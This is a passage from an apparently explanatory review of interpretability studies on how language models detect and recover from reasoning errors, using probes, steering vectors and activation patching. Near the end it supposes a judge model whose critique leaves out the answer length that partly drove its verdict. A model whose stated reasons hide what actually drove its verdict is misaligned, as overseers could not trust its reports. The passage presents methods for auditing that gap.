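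Goel and colleagues also used the probe to trigger corrections. One method had the model redo the previous step when the probe flagged an error. On 65 corrupted problems, this corrected 21 of Qwen2.5-3B's wrong answers but made 16 right ones wrong. Another method, which chose the continuation with the lowest error score, corrected four answers and made one wrong. *LLM Reasoning as Trajectories* (2026) reports a similar trade-off for a different method, which corrected 26 of the 90 wrong solutions that a predictor had flagged but made 14 right ones wrong. Like revision after a critique, these methods test whether the signal is useful to an outside system, not whether the model itself uses it.

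### Silent recovery and steering

In *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*, Phan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) found better evidence of a causal effect. They inserted arithmetic mistakes at the start of models' reasoning. In one problem, a woman has 16 duck eggs, uses three for breakfast and four for muffins, and sells the rest for $2 each. The researchers inserted "3 + 4 = 6". The model carried this mistake through its reasoning and got $20, but its final answer used 3 + 4 = 7 and gave the correct total of $18.

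Three models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 recovered silently on 55–78% of school mathematics problems, and corrected the mistake openly on fewer than 6%. Recovery was also common on newly written problems, so memorised answers don't explain it. The models still recovered when the researchers hid the question, which they take as evidence that the models did not just solve the problem again. But the reasoning still contained the numbers 3 and 4, so a model could redo the sum without detecting that the first result was wrong.

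This could also explain why the models rarely recovered from their own mistakes. Phan and colleagues report that silent recovery occurred in at most 1.9% of ordinary responses. Most of those responses contained no mistake, so it is fairer to count only the ones with wrong reasoning. Among these, the recovery rate is between 0% and 11%, still far below the rate for inserted mistakes. A model that redoes 3 + 4 will get 7, but it may well repeat a mistake it made by itself.

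*Self-Correction Bench* (2025) describes a useful control in which the same error appears once as the user's and once as the model's own. A model that corrects the error only when it seems to be the user's has the necessary knowledge but doesn't apply it to its own work.

To test for a causal effect, Phan and colleagues compared 1,000 pairs of runs. Each pair had one run with an inserted mistake and one without, and both ended in the right answer. They took the average difference in activations during the final answer and called this direction the critique vector. They then added or subtracted it while models looked for the first wrong step in other solutions.

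Adding the vector raised overall accuracy on this task by 1.8 to 2.5 points in the four models, and subtracting it lowered accuracy by 1.5 to 4.2 points. A vector derived from harder problems had a larger effect. On difficult solutions, subtracting it cut the 32B model's accuracy from 67.7% to 47.5%. The researchers used the model's input representation of the word "wrong" as a control, and it had small and inconsistent effects. Random vectors of the same size as the critique vector would have been a better control, since almost any large change can disrupt a model.

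Subtracting the vector also lowered accuracy on some ordinary mathematics tests, so part of the drop in error detection may come from general damage to the model, though such damage can't easily explain why adding the vector helped. The results are fairly good evidence that activations along this direction can affect a model's judgement of where a solution goes wrong.

### Why the studies disagree

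The studies used different models, errors and interventions, and measured different outcomes. *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues, 2026) is the most relevant comparison because it covers a model's verdicts on its own answers.

Gemma 3 27B answered general-knowledge questions and later judged whether its answers were correct. It accepted 98% of its right answers and 68% of its wrong ones. A probe on the model's activations at the line break after the answer predicted these verdicts with an AUROC of 0.99. Predictions from the model's stated confidence, the probability of its answer and the answer's correctness reached at most 0.91. The line break came before the request for a verdict, so the model had already encoded information about its later verdict.

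The researchers then disrupted the information about the answer and restored only the activations at the line break, which brought back the model's ability to detect errors. Probes could also predict the verdict from several later positions, but the activations there did not affect it.

| Study | Errors | What the researchers changed | Outcome measured | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yuan and colleagues | Model's own, in mathematics | Activations, choice of solution, or a request to revise | Correct answers | Small gains or damage |
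| Goel and colleagues | Inserted in earlier steps | Text of a step, or choice of continuation | Correct answers | Mixed |
| Phan and colleagues | Inserted, or marked in other solutions | Activations along the critique vector | Error detection and correct answers | Both changed |
| Kumaran and colleagues | Model's own, in factual answers | Activations at the line break | Verdict on the answer | Error detection returned |

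Much of the disagreement is probably because the studies measured different outcomes. A signal can cause a model to reject an answer even if the model doesn't know the right one, so Kumaran and colleagues could find an effect on verdicts even though Yuan and colleagues failed to improve answers.

The directions were different too. A probe for correctness can pick up anything that accompanies wrong answers, including the difficulty of the question. Phan and colleagues derived their direction by comparing runs in which the model recovered from an inserted mistake with runs on the same questions that contained no mistake. Question difficulty therefore can't explain their direction, although the mere presence of a mistake in the reasoning might explain part of it. They also trained a separate probe to distinguish successful from unsuccessful recovery, and it reached an AUROC of at least 0.89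 on school mathematics problems. But it read activations while the model was writing its final answer, when recovery had already succeeded or failed. Goel and colleagues tried to predict the outcome earlier, with a probe trained only to detect corruption.

Phan and colleagues also used models trained to reason at length, which may rely more on internal checks. The existing results can't separate the effect of this training from the effects of the other differences. A much more informative study would apply both kinds of direction to the same model, test it on its own errors and on inserted ones, and measure both verdicts and corrections.

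### Connecting a signal to the verdict

Much of the information in a model's activations may have no effect on a particular verdict, so the experimenter has to change the signal that represents a suspected reason and ask again to see whether the verdict changes.

Suppose a judge gives the Minecraft summary a 0.85 probability of being flawed, and its critique mentions only the video game. The experimenter trains a probe on other answers to find a direction for shortness in the judge's activations, then sets the summary's value along that direction to the average for all answers. If the probability falls to 0.50, while equally large changes in random directions leave it between 0.82 and 0.87, the verdict depended partly on the summary's length, which the critique omitted. If the probability stays at 0.85, the probe shows only that the activations record length.

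Replacing a signal with a normal value gives better evidence than adding a large amount of it, because a large addition can cause a decision the model would not otherwise have made. In the "Baby Shark" experiment, for example, the researchers' shift changed the model's decision but didn't show why the model had originally declined.

A general "wrong answer" direction is also too broad for this test. Removing it might change the verdict from "flawed" to "good" without showing whether the original verdict was due to the missing video game, the sentences about the characters or the length. The experimenter needs a separate direction for each possible reason. This also requires access to the model's activations, which companies usually don't give to outside auditors of commercial models.
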